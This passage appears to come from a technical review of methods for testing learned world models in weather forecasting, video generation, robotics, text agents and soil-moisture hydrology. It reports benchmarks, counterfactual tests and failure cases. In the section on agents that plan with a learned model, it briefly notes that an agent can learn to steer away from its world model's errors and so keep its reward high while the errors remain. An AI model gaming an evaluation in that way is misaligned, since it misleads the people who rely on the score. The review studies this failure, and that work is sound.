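Here Z is the height of a pressure surface, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed, g is gravity and f now stands for the strength of the Coriolis effect. At latitude 20°, a wind of 50 m/s at 100 km from the centre requires the pressure surface to rise by about 2.8 m per kilometre. A wind of 35 m/s requires only half that slope, so a forecast with the steeper slope and the weaker wind is badly out of balance. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that forecasts from the learned model FourCastNet broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, while ERA5 satisfied it.

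### Storms stronger than any in training

In their main experiment, Sun and colleagues tested extrapolation by removing every training sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which excludes roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. They trained five copies of FourCastNet on the remaining data and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023, whose pressure falls below about 970 hPa.

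These networks predicted global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of strong cyclones about as well as networks trained on the full dataset. But the storms they predicted almost stopped intensifying near the 988 hPa limit and barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast started with a storm already beyond the limit, the network weakened it. Removing the same number of samples at random didn't cause this failure, so the cause was the missing storms, not the smaller dataset. The broken wind balance doesn't explain the failure either, because the networks trained on the full dataset also broke it.

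Networks trained without strong storms in only one ocean basin did much better there, and many of their forecasts had pressures well below 970 hPa. They had apparently learned from similar storms elsewhere. Strong winter storms outside the tropics, which also have very low pressure, didn't help, presumably because they work differently. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* makes a similar case for the record rainfall in Dubai in 2024.

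Pangu-Weather also has trouble with extremes. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected cases from 2020 in which a place broke its 1979–2017 record for the month, including 162,751 heat records. Neighbouring grid points often belong to the same heatwave, so there were far fewer independent events. HRES beat Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi on heat, cold and wind records at nearly all forecast lengths. The learned models generally did better than HRES on ordinary wind, and all but Pangu-Weather generally did better on ordinary temperature. The further a record exceeded the old one, the more the learned models underestimated it, as if their forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit.

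*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicts cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but does worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

Current models are much better at forecasting cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained partly on a database of past cyclones. For storms from 2023–2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size were as accurate as those leading operational models made a day or more closer to the event. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) likewise reports several improvements in recent learned models across 178 cyclones. Neither result overturns the experiment by Sun and colleagues, because nobody withheld strong storms from these models' training data. Adding examples of a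 rare event is a sensible way to improve forecasts, but the model is then fitted to that event. Neither Sun's group nor Zhang's tested a hybrid model, so their results don't show whether adding explicit equations for air flow would remove the limit.

### Comparing how forecasts evolve

Two studies measure how the weather in a forecast develops as well as where it ends up. Fang and Mengaldo (2025), in *Dynamical errors in machine learning forecasts*, estimate how long each state persists and its local dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the weather can depart from that state. Forecasts of surface pressure from Pangu-Weather and GraphCast had too low a local dimension, and the range of behaviour shrank over ten days. Across the systems they studied, the model with the smallest forecast error did not always have the most accurate dynamics.

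Lassen and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a more specific test. They studied the Northern Annular Mode, an index of the circulation around the Arctic, on 772 winter dates when its value high in the atmosphere was close to neutral. They searched ERA5 for earlier conditions, such as wave activity over the preceding weeks, that predicted how the index would change. They selected 672 relationships that held across different winters before checking whether forecasts from the same dates reproduced them.

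FengWu had the smallest ordinary forecast errors throughout. On days 6–10, its average temperature error was 1.76 °C, compared with 2.17 °C for Pangu-Weather. But its error in the average index predicted by these relationships was 0.15, compared with 0.09 for Pangu-Weather, so Pangu-Weather reproduced this part of the dynamics better despite its less accurate forecasts.

Fixing the relationships beforehand prevents the researchers from choosing ones that favour a particular model. The dates are less independent, because most of the winters fall within Pangu-Weather's training period. The relationships are statistical, so a model can reproduce them without having the right causes. Some of the relationships also depend on weather from weeks earlier, so a model that receives only the latest state may miss them because it lacks the necessary information.

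Lassen and colleagues also explain why physical checks can't confirm that a model has the right mechanism. Each physical law that the model satisfies rules out some wrong mechanisms, but those that remain may still be far from the true one.

### Passing on patterns and failing on size

Pangu-Weather passed the four idealised tests but lacks the butterfly effect and underestimates record-breaking weather. These results are compatible. A small disturbance to average weather tests how the network responds near states that are common in its training data. It can learn the effect of a little more warmth or a slightly deeper trough from thousands of slightly different days. Predicting a record storm depends on how the network behaves far from those days, where the training data don't prevent its predictions from levelling off.

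The sudden low in the adjustment experiment was also unlike anything in training, but it was the combination that was unfamiliar, since a 100 m dip and a 10 m/s wind are each common. FourCastNet likewise did better on strong storms in a new ocean than on storms stronger than any in its training data. Learned weather models may be fairly good at recombining familiar effects and poor at extending them, although nobody has tested this directly on one model. Running the hurricane experiment on the FourCastNet trained without strong storms could test it. A moist low might grow and a dry one die, as physics requires, while every storm stopped deepening near 980 hPa, an error that a map of the tracks would not show.

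Comparing patterns also doesn't test the size of a response. The maps would have had the same shape if the tropical heating had produced waves of 30 m or 300 m in the same places. Doubling a weak heating should roughly double the early response, which is easy to check without another model. Running the same heating in several physics-based models would then show whether the 100 m response falls within their range.

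The size of the perturbation matters most when researchers use a learned model to find out what weather is possible. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used an optimiser to search for small changes to the weather before Hurricane Fiona in 2022 that would turn the storm towards the United States, as Hurricane Sandy turned in 2012. The resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. An optimiser will exploit an error in the weather model as readily as a real instability in the atmosphere. A physics-based model should therefore reproduce the storm from the same starting state before anyone designs a sea wall for it.

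## Testing video and robot world models by their response to actions

Pangu-Weather has no input for actions, so Hakim and Masanam had to add their own disturbances to the atmosphere. A robot world model does have such an input. It predicts the next camera image from the images so far and the robot's next action:

x̂(t + 1) = M(x(1), …, x(t), a(t))

In a rollout, the model predicts an image, adds it to the history, receives the next action and predicts again. A video generator usually starts from one image and takes a text description in place of the action.

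Training rewards the model for producing images like those in the recordings, and a model that has learned a wrong rule can still do this well. If nearly every recording of a gripper closing near a piece of fruit ends with the fruit in the air, the rule "fruit rises when the gripper closes" will predict nearly every frame. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares predictions with real robot runs and shows a case in which the robot missed the fruit but the model predicted a successful grasp. The predicted video looks plausible, so the error can be seen only by comparing it with the recording of the real robot.

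### Branching from one starting point

The basic test has four steps:

1. Save the state of the environment, and give the model the images up to that moment.
2. Run both with the original action.
3. Return both to the starting point and run them with a changed action.
4. Compare how the change altered the outcome in each.

A simulator can return to exactly the same starting point, which a laboratory can only approximate. Many video models use random noise to generate their images, so the researcher should use the same noise in both runs. Otherwise, part of the difference between the runs will come from the noise.

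Shindo, Deng and colleagues use branching to train game-playing programs in *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (2026). They consider branching stricter than replaying recorded actions, because someone can adjust a model until it fits a recording.

The comparison should include variables that images don't show, such as mass and friction. Suppose a robot has three blocks that look identical. It releases each block at a speed v of 1 m/s, and the block slides v²/(2μg) metres, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. It then pushes each block from rest for one second with a force F of 5 newtons, which moves the block (F/m − μg)/2 metres, where m is its mass.

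| Block | Slide after release | Distance during the push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg, friction 0.2 | 26 cm | 152 cm |
| 2 kg, friction 0.2 | 26 cm | 27 cm |
| 1 kg, friction 0.4 | 13 cm | 54 cm |

The slide reveals the friction but not the mass, which cancels out of the formula. The push depends on both, so the two actions together determine the block's friction and mass.

A photograph alone doesn't show which block is in it, so a wrong prediction from a model that receives only a photograph would not be evidence of a wrong mechanism. The researcher should first give the model images of the block sliding, then change the action. If the block slides 26 cm from a starting speed of 1 m/s, the correct prediction for 2 m/s is 102 cm. A model that wrongly makes distance proportional to speed would predict 51 cm.

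### Physical laws in generated video

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether video models can learn physical laws from images alone. According to the study's project page, they trained standard video models on clips from a two-dimensional simulator in which plain shapes obey laws such as inertia and the conservation of energy. The simulator could generate as much training data as they wanted, so they could increase the data and the model size together.

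Kang and colleagues report that the models generalised perfectly to new clips of the same kind as the training clips, improved gradually with scale on new combinations of familiar elements, and failed on conditions outside the training range. Outside that range, the models copied the closest training example, which they chose mainly by colour, then by size, velocity and shape. In mechanics, colour, unlike velocity, doesn't affect what happens next, so this ranking is good evidence that the models had not learned the law. It suggests, for instance, that if all the training clips showed red balls or blue squares, a blue ball would tend to move like the squares.

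These models learned from a very simple world, so commercial models trained on far more varied video might do better. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tests such models with Physics-IQ, a set of 66 filmed experiments on solids, fluids, heat, light and magnetism. Three cameras recorded each experiment twice, giving 396 eight-second videos. A model receives the beginning of a video and a description, and must generate the last five seconds. The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real one in where, when and how strongly things move, and in the pixels themselves.

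The second recording shows how much a real experiment varies between runs. If the movement in the two recordings overlaps by 0.8 and the model's movement overlaps with the first recording by 0.4, the model scores 0.4/0.8, or 50%, on that measure. The original study found little relationship between how realistic a model's videos looked and how well it predicted the physics.

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the benchmark and found that it also measured other things. The descriptions for 69 of the 198 test videos were unclear or wrong, and 59 videos contained movement unrelated to the experiment. In one case, the description mentioned a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck but did not indicate the ball's speed. A model generated a ball that stopped, which may be physically correct for a slow ball.

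Correcting these faults and scoring each video separately changed the ranking of six models considerably (Kendall's τ = 0.46, where 1 means the same order). Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, and P-Video from fourth to last. *K2V* (2026) reports later scores on the corrected benchmark, where 100 means that the generated video is as close to the first recording as the second recording is. Grok Imagine Video came seventh with 34.8, Hunyuan Video 1.5 came ninth with 33.4, and P-Video came seventeenth with 25.3.

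Current models are therefore far from reproducing these experiments. But even a high score would not show that a model responds correctly when conditions change, because each experiment has only one set of conditions.

### Changing gravity, friction and speed

In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 20 types of household scene in a simulator, such as a sliding book that knocks a can onto a shelf. They gave ten video models the first image of a scene and a description that stated its gravity, friction or starting speed, and they varied these conditions. For each generated video, they reran the scene in the simulator with different values and found the value that best reproduced the video's movement.

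This method has to hold the other conditions fixed. A sliding object decelerates at μg, so its motion determines only the product of the friction coefficient and gravity, just as river flow determined only the product ac in the two catchment models. On videos from the simulator itself, the method recovered gravity, friction and speed with errors of 3.6%, 1.4% and 1.1%.

The lowest errors for the video models were more than ten times as large. MiniMax-H3 had the smallest gravity error of the ten, yet when the description specified the Moon's gravity (1.62 m/s²), the objects in one of its videos fell as if gravity were 11.8 m/s², which is stronger than Earth's. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between requested and recovered gravity was between −0.13 and 0.16, compared with 0.77 for the simulator's videos.

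The researchers also used 51 pairs of videos in which a small change reverses the outcome. For example, the can reaches the shelf only if the book is moving fast enough. A model that ignores the speed will show the same outcome twice, so it will get half of the individual videos right but never both videos in a pair. MiniMax-H3 got 67% to 70% of individual outcomes right near such a reversal, but it got both outcomes right in only 19% to 23% of pairs. The best model on pairs, Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, got both right in 31% of pairs with one style of description and 42% with another.

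Those pair scores probably understate what the models can do. An automatic judge decided what happened in each video, and it agreed with people on only 79% of events. If its mistakes were independent, even a perfect model would score only about 62% on pairs (0.79 × 0.79). The models still fell well short of that, even though some of the descriptions stated the expected outcome.

When a description states the outcome, a model's success is hard to interpret. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes that a generated apple may fall because the model represents the dynamics or only because the text mentions falling. A description should therefore give the conditions but not the result.

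A model might also represent gravity well but fail to connect it with a number in a sentence. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on their simulated videos, which reduced its errors even for types of interaction missing from the fine-tuning data. Training it further with a separate input for the numbers reduced the errors again. This suggests that the model failed partly because of how it received the numbers, although the second improvement may also have come from the extra training.

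Reading and editing the model's activations could help separate these explanations. Before a block moves, a probe for friction can use only the block's appearance, such as an icy surface. After the block slides, friction can be calculated from its positions, so the probe needs the same baseline as the force probe on the orbit networks. If the network uses the friction it represents, doubling that value in its activations should halve the distance the block slides next. Li and colleagues mention work that probes video models for such properties, but their benchmark tests only the output.

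### Robot models that exaggerate success

*WorldSimProbe* (Co, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests six open-source robot world models on more than 18,000 cases from the robot simulators RoboTwin, ManiSkill and LIBERO. It checks separately whether each action produces the right arm movement and whether that movement has the right effect on objects. An error in either step could make a model show a grasp that should have failed. The model might move the gripper to an object that the action would have missed, or show the object being lifted when the gripper never touched it.

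The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the six models, out of 100.

| Test | RoboTwin | ManiSkill | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to one action | 35–52 | 33–68 | 49–77 |
| Actions borrowed from a different task | 46–64 | 77–83 | 42–62 |
| Actions from different people and robot controllers | 35–62 | 73–78 | 44–51 |
| Objects stay still when nothing touches them | 40–70 | 37–76 | 58–78 |
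| The right kind of interaction, such as pushing or dropping | 21–30 | 16–20 | 22–25 |

To test responses to small changes, the researchers perturbed an action by a small amount and by a larger one. They divided the change in the video from the smaller perturbation by the change from the larger one to get a ratio r, and compared it with the simulator's ratio r*. The score, as a percentage, is r/r* if r is below r* and (1 − r)/(1 − r*) if it is above. A ratio picked at random between 0 and 1 would score 50 on average, whatever the value of r*. Only one of the six models scored above 50 on RoboTwin.

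In a simulated cube-stacking test, a perturbation of 0.05 was enough to make the robot fail consistently. LingBot-VA didn't predict consistent failure until the perturbation reached 0.374, and Cosmos-3-Nano didn't until 1.78, more than 35 times the true limit. A robot planning with either model would therefore be given predictions of success for movements too careless to work.

False contact was also common. When the gripper appeared to have grasped an object but the action couldn't have produced a grip, the models kept the object still in only 39% of cases on average. They did better, at 75%, when the researchers only added another object that should stay put. A model could pass this test by freezing the whole scene, so Co and colleagues gave no credit unless the arm moved.

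In the last test, another AI model had to identify the interaction in each video from eight possibilities, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Tapping was the easiest interaction, while shaking almost never appeared correctly. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports a newer model that scores 37.1 on this test in LIBERO, compared with 25.0 for the best of the original six. The newer model also scores 67.9 on borrowed actions, compared with 61.7.

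Automatic judges can miss these failures. When Co and colleagues tested unfamiliar actions, a judge given only the video scored the model as following the action in 91.7% of cases. People who rated the same videos put the figure at only 42.2%. On one robot task, the researchers also used three of the models to generate training data for robot controllers. The controllers succeeded 78% to 86% of the time on ordinary trajectories, but 53%, 34% and 21% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Their ranking on unfamiliar trajectories matched the ranking of the models by accuracy on unfamiliar actions.

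### How copying inflates accuracy

Most things stay the same after a single action. Suppose an environment has 100 variables and an action changes five. A model that copies the old state scores 95% while predicting none of the changes. A model that predicts all five changes correctly but wrongly alters six other variables scores only 94%.

A better measure considers only the changes and combines their precision and recall:

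F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Copying gets an F₁ of 0. The second model predicts eleven changes, including all five real ones, so its precision is 5/11, its recall is 1 and its F₁ is 0.63.

The same problem affects video. In tests by Li and colleagues, repeating the first frame for the whole clip beat all ten models on two standard measures of image similarity and on object position error.

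*SCRATCHWORLD* (Lin, 2026) measures this effect in programs written in Scratch, a visual programming language. In one game, the player moves a basket to catch apples. The state has 496 variables, and pressing the right arrow changes only six of them, so copying the previous state scores 98.8%. The basket starts at position 208 and normally moves 40 steps, but the edge of the screen stops it at 240. A prediction of 248 correctly includes a change in position but has the wrong value, so it earns no credit on Lin's main measure.

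Seven language models received the current state and an action, and had to predict what would change. On small programs that Lin generated for the test, Claude Opus 5 did best with an F₁ of 30.0%, and four models scored 5% or less. A simple hand-written rule scored 10.3%. On real Scratch projects, every model scored zero. Only 17 cases from the small programs included any changes, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

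Scoring a model only on changes would create the opposite problem, because it could do well by always predicting that something changes. Lin therefore scores cases without changes separately. On questions about what would follow from an altered action or starting condition, Kimi K3 had the highest F₁ for changes, 40.4%, but recognised only 37.0% of the cases in which nothing changed. DeepSeek V4 Flash recognised all the cases without changes, but its F₁ for changes was 19.7%.

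### Missing information or a wrong mechanism

In the main Scratch test, the models couldn't see the program. The state doesn't include the rule that the arrow moves the basket 40 steps, so a wrong answer may only mean that the model lacked the rule. When Lin repeated the test with the full program in the prompt, every model's F₁ rose by between 22 and 52 points. The best model still reached only 55.4%, although running the program gives the right answer every time. Missing information therefore explains much of the original failure, but the remaining errors show that the models couldn't reliably apply the rules they were given.

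In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict what an agent will observe after each action in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. On new examples, 99.7% of the predictions matched the real text exactly when the answer followed from what the agent had already observed, but only 26% did when the action revealed objects the agent had not yet seen.

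The lower figure isn't good evidence of a wrong mechanism. If a closed drawer is equally likely to contain any one of four objects, even a model with perfect rules will predict the right one only 25% of the time. A fairer test would compare the probability the model gives each object with how often that object appears in such drawers. The researcher could also let the agent open the drawer, close it and open it again. A model with the right mechanism should be uncertain about the contents before the first opening and predict them correctly before the second.

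Exact predictions of familiar observations don't show that the model has learned the game's rules either. Many actions in such a game have routine results, so the 99.7% could include many easy cases. Testing rare actions from the same state, such as trying to heat an object that the agent has already put down, would show whether the model applies the rules or repeats common replies.

### Agents that plan with a learned model

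Some agents use a world model that never has to predict an image. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), uses three learned functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

MuZero learns three functions. The first turns observations into an internal state. The second takes an imagined action and predicts the reward and the next internal state. The third estimates the future reward from that state and gives each possible action a probability. MuZero uses these functions to search through possible actions before it chooses one. In the Atari game Alien, it scored 713,387 points, compared with 6,371 for a human player.

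A model like MuZero's can ignore the scenery and still serve its purpose, which is to predict rewards and values. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) tested whether it predicts values correctly when the actions come from a policy, or way of choosing actions, that it didn't encounter in training. Its predictions were often wrong, which limits how far planning can improve on what the agent already does. MuZero partly avoids this problem because its search favours actions to which it already gives a high probability, and the model is more accurate for those actions. A high score in the Atari game Alien therefore doesn't establish that the model would be right about actions MuZero rarely considers.

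Reka's *WorldModelGym* measures how well an agent acts when it relies on a world model's predictions. The benchmark uses an agent that already plays well and no longer learns. It records the agent's average reward R₁ in the real environment, then replaces the agent's observations with the model's predictions. The agent's actions still take effect in the real environment, where it now earns R₂. The score is R₂/R₁, so a drop in reward from 200 to 150 gives a score of 75%. In environments with random events, the model receives real observations at fixed intervals, because even a perfect model can't predict which random event will occur.

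Fixing the agent in advance matters because an agent that trains inside a world model can learn to avoid the situations the model gets wrong, which keeps its reward high while the errors remain. But retention tests the world model only on what the agent needs to observe. An agent that has memorised a winning sequence of actions would keep its full reward even if the world model showed it a blank screen. Running the same agent on a frozen first image would show how much of the reward depends on the model's predictions.

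Better prediction also doesn't necessarily explain why an agent improves after learning to predict. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict the next observation in ALFWorld and rewarded it for close predictions. As a control, they rewarded another copy for matching an observation from a different moment, so its target was realistic but wrong. They rewarded a third copy at random. The table shows how often each copy predicted correctly and how often it completed a task in one attempt, with and without a list of the permitted actions.

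| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Success with the list | Success without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| For the true next observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 9.0% |
| For a mismatched observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 14.5% |
| At random | 52.8% | 30.4% | 14.3% |

With the list, training on the true observations raised success by 25.8 points, but training on mismatched observations raised it by 23.1. Without the list, the copy with the most accurate predictions was the least successful of the three trained copies. All three considered alternative actions more often than the untrained model and spent less time repeating the same actions. These changes probably account for much of the improvement. Comparing only the first two rows would have made the gain look like the result of a better world model.

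Accurate predictions can still help when the agent consults them. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, an agent proposed four actions at each step and completed 56.9% of tasks when it took the most common proposal. When it chose the action with the most promising predicted result, success rose to 61.7% with an untrained world model and 66.4% with a trained one. Using the real results instead of predictions raised success to 70.4%, but removing newly revealed objects from those results lowered it to 59.1%. Much of the benefit of looking ahead in this game therefore came from learning where objects were, which even a world model with perfect rules cannot reliably predict.

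## A complete test on soil water the model was never shown

Researchers can check a robot world model against a simulator, which they can reset to the same starting point and run again with a different action. They can't reset outdoor soil, so after a storm in Oklahoma, nobody can measure how dry the ground would have been without it. Most of the ground also has no sensor in it.

In *Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a world model for this situation, LandWM, and tested it in many of the ways described so far. LandWM covers the southern Great Plains of the United States, divided into 10,260 cells about 9 km across. It moves forward six hours at a time, with rain as the action. It learns from satellite signals and never receives a soil-moisture value, so soil moisture is a held-out variable. Separate tests are needed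 to check whether a designated variable in the model represents soil moisture and whether that variable responds correctly to rain.

### How LandWM links rain, soil and satellite signals

LandWM's state contains five amounts of water for each cell, in millimetres: in the top 5 cm of soil, in the root zone, deeper down, standing on the surface and in plants. It also contains 96 unlabelled numbers for whatever else matters, such as the roughness of the ground.

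Soil moisture, θ, can be read directly from S, the amount of water in the top layer. The layer is 50 mm thick, so θ = S/50. If the layer holds 10 mm of water, θ is 0.20, meaning water takes up 20% of the soil's volume.

At each step, the top layer follows a water balance:

S(t + 1) = S(t) + I − E − D

Here I is the water that soaks in, E is the water lost to the air and to plants, and D is the water that drains into the root zone. A neural network computes these flows from the state, rain and weather of the cell and its eight neighbours, but it can only divide up water that exists. Suppose the top layer can hold 20 mm and contains 8 mm when 15 mm of rain falls. At most 12 mm can soak in, and the rest must stand on the surface, run off or evaporate. No water moves between cells.

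Formulas from physics then convert the state into the signals that two satellite missions should record. SMAP measures the microwaves that the ground emits. For bare soil, the formula reduces to

brightness = (1 − r) × temperature

where r is the share of microwaves that the surface reflects. Wet soil reflects more, so it emits less. At 300 kelvin, raising r from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the brightness from 270 to 210 kelvin. The full formula also allows for rough ground and plants.

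CYGNSS picks up GPS signals that bounce off the ground. The share of the signal that survives is

Γ = R² × exp(−(2kσ cos i)²) × exp(−2τ / cos i)

R depends on soil moisture. The first exponential is the loss from ground roughness σ, where k is 2π divided by the wavelength and i is the signal's angle from the vertical. The second is the loss from plants of opacity τ, which the signal passes through on its way down and back up.

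A small network can correct each formula's output by at most 2 kelvin or 1 decibel, so large changes in the predicted signals must come from the physics. The formulas also set the scale of S. If S were always half the true value, as in catchment model B, the predicted signals would be wrong unless errors in roughness or plant opacity happened to cancel the mistake.

During training, LandWM receives satellite measurements for ten days and then runs for up to ten more on rain and weather alone. It has to predict each measurement before receiving it, so it can't score well by copying. Li and colleagues excluded weather variables that come from land models, such as ground temperature, because these could reveal how wet the soil was.

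They also trained versions with parts replaced. One keeps the water balance but replaces the observation formulas with neural networks. Another keeps the formulas but replaces the water balance with a gated recurrent unit, a network that carries a memory from step to step like an LSTM. A fully neural version replaces both.

### A synthetic world with known soil moisture

Yu, Fennel and colleagues (2019) describe twin experiments in *Evaluation of nonidentical versus identical twin approaches for observation impact assessments*. The researcher treats one simulation as the truth, samples artificial measurements from it and feeds them to a second simulation. The researcher then checks whether the second simulation comes closer to the truth than it would without the measurements.

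Two simulations are identical twins if they come from the same model and differ only in their starting values or outside conditions. This makes the test too easy in some respects, because the simulation under test already has the right rules. Yu and colleagues compared this design with one that used two different models, in a study of the Gulf of Mexico. The identical-twin design overstated the benefit of measuring the sea's surface and understated the benefit of measuring temperature and salinity at depth. A standard check of whether errors grew at realistic rates did not reveal the problem, because both designs passed it.

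Li and colleagues gave their synthetic land different rules from LandWM's for how water soaks in, drains and collects on the surface. The land's properties also varied from place to place in ways the model never saw directly. But the simulated satellite signals came from the same formulas that LandWM uses, so this first test was a harder test of the water balance than of the observation formulas.

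The table gives results for ten-day rollouts. Forecast error is the average of −log p, where p is the probability density the model gave to each SMAP measurement, so lower is better. The other columns are correlations with the true values.

| Version | Forecast error | Soil moisture, direct readout | Soil moisture, trained probe | Effect of rain, direct readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LandWM | 3.90 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
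| Neural observation formulas | 3.95 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Recurrent transition | 3.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Fully neural | 3.86 | −0.10 | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| LandWM without rain | 6.44 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Anyone choosing by forecast error would reject only the version without rain. The fully neural version forecasts slightly better than LandWM, but its designated variable has no useful relation to soil moisture.

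That negative correlation isn't evidence of a wrong mechanism, though. Nothing in the fully neural design connects that variable to soil water, so one would expect a correlation near zero. The result with neural observation formulas is more informative because that version keeps the water balance. Rain still enters a layer with limited capacity and drains out of it, but this wasn't enough to make the layer's contents match soil moisture, because the variable got its meaning from the original observation formulas.

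The probe scores are less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. A ridge regression fitted to predict true soil moisture from past rain reached 0.75 without any world model. Much of what the probes recovered could therefore have been stored information about past rain.

The networks differed most clearly from this baseline when Li and colleagues removed from both the synthetic world and the models all rain after the last satellite measurement. The effect of the rain is soil moisture with rain minus soil moisture without it. With a trained probe, all four versions in the table that received rain matched the true effect with a correlation of at least 0.97. The regression reached 0.79 and captured only about 65% of the effect's size. The networks had learned more about rain than its correlation with later soil moisture, even where the designated variable was useless.

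The synthetic world also showed that a forecast score may reveal little about a missing rule. Soil holds some water that neither plants nor gravity can remove, so LandWM sets a minimum soil water level. Removing the minimum raised forecast error only from 3.90 to 3.97, but it raised the typical drying time after rain from 3.0 to 4.8 days, compared with a true value of 2.7 days. Drying time here is the time the extra moisture takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value.

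### Synthetic worlds that break the model's assumptions

Since LandWM's observation formulas were exactly right in the first synthetic world, Li and colleagues built two more. In one, water also ran downhill into neighbouring cells and seeped sideways underground, and farmers irrigated 20% of the cells. LandWM can't represent flow between cells, and its only information about the irrigation comes from the satellite signals.

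In the other, the signals came from different physics, such as another formula for how moisture affects reflection and a 30-day lag in the plants' effect. These changes typically shifted SMAP's two measurements by 6.4 and 13.6 kelvin, compared with measurement noise of 1.5 kelvin.

| Synthetic world | LandWM | Neural observation formulas | Fully neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.18 | −0.10 |
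| Sideways flow and hidden irrigation | 0.78 | 0.20 | −0.26 |
| Different satellite physics | 0.81 | 0.00 | −0.18 |

These are correlations between the direct readout and true soil moisture. Trained probes again recovered soil moisture from every version, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.81.

The different satellite physics distorted the size of the response more. LandWM overestimated the effect of rain by about 25%, compared with 8% in the original world. Real satellite signals never follow a formula exactly, so a similar error is likely outside the synthetic world too. Each of the two extra worlds broke only one assumption, and breaking both at once would be a more realistic test. Most of the replacement versions also had only one training run in each of these worlds.

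### Twenty-eight soil sensors

For the real test, Li and colleagues trained the models on data from August 2018 to December 2023, then compared the models' soil moisture for 2024 with readings from sensors 5 cm deep at 28 weather and farming stations. They didn't use the station data to train or select any of the versions below. The table gives the median correlation across stations while the models kept receiving satellite measurements, and the forecast error for SMAP in rollouts.

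| Version | Forecast error | Direct readout | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LandWM | 5.41 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Neural observation formulas | 5.40 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Recurrent transition | 5.37 | 0.81 | – |
| Fully neural | 5.34 | −0.04 | 0.81 |

The pattern from the synthetic world appears here too. LandWM's direct readout also did slightly better than SMAP Level-4 (0.79), an operational product that combines the same satellite's measurements with a physics-based land model.

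Li and colleagues also compared the level and variability of soil moisture, which correlation ignores. Across three training runs, LandWM's median bias at the stations ranged from −0.016 to +0.003, and its soil moisture varied between 0.98 and 1.16 times as much as the sensors' readings. But its average was too high by more than roughly 0.04 at about a quarter of the stations and too low by more than that at about another quarter, which is a large error for soil whose moisture might average 0.20.

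The direct readout could also mislead because a stronger reflection can come from either wetter soil or smoother ground, and LandWM's unlabelled numbers help to set the roughness. Li and colleagues therefore retrained the model with those numbers removed from the observation formulas. The correlation with the sensors fell only to 0.78, so the surface layer does carry most of the moisture signal. Separate training runs of the full model also agreed almost exactly on soil moisture throughout the region (a median correlation of 0.99), although they would also agree if they shared an error in the formulas.

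After fixing the settings, the researchers ran a single evaluation on data from January to September 2025, when only 18 stations reported. LandWM's correlation fell to 0.71 and SMAP Level-4's to 0.63. The version with neural observation formulas was still far lower, at 0.37.

This is strong evidence that the surface variable represents soil moisture in this region, but much weaker evidence that the model has the right rules for rain. The observation formulas already describe how soil moisture affects microwaves, so a model that adjusts its state to fit the satellite data will tend towards the right moisture whatever its rules are. The recurrent transition, which has no water balance, still scored 0.81.

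### Storms that the rain data missed

A regression on past rain also did nearly as well as LandWM at the stations, with a correlation of 0.79 in 2024 compared with LandWM's 0.82. Li and colleagues fitted the regression to each sensor, using recent temperature and sunshine along with rain totals that gave older rain less weight, over periods from six hours to 30 days. LandWM used no sensor data, but its result might still reflect little more than keeping track of past rain.

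The two methods have to differ when the rain data are wrong. Both get their rain data from IMERG, a satellite product that sometimes misses storms or reports rain that never fell. Only LandWM can detect these errors, because wet soil changes the microwave signals even if IMERG recorded no storm.

Li and colleagues searched 2024 and 2025 for days when a station's rain gauge and IMERG disagreed. They measured how much soil moisture changed from the start of each of those days to the following day.

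| Type of day | Number of cases | Sensor | Regression | LandWM | LandWM closer to the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMERG missed at least 10 mm | 36 | +0.052 | −0.001 | +0.009 | 26–28 |
| IMERG missed at least 20 mm | 11 | +0.085 | −0.002 | +0.008 | 9–10 |
| IMERG falsely reported at least 10 mm | 54 | −0.003 | +0.037 | +0.030 | 31–36 |
| IMERG falsely reported at least 20 mm | 19 | 0.000 | +0.068 | +0.038 | 14–15 |

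The changes are medians, and the ranges in the last column cover three training runs. On days when both instruments recorded at least 10 mm, neither method was clearly closer to the sensor readings.

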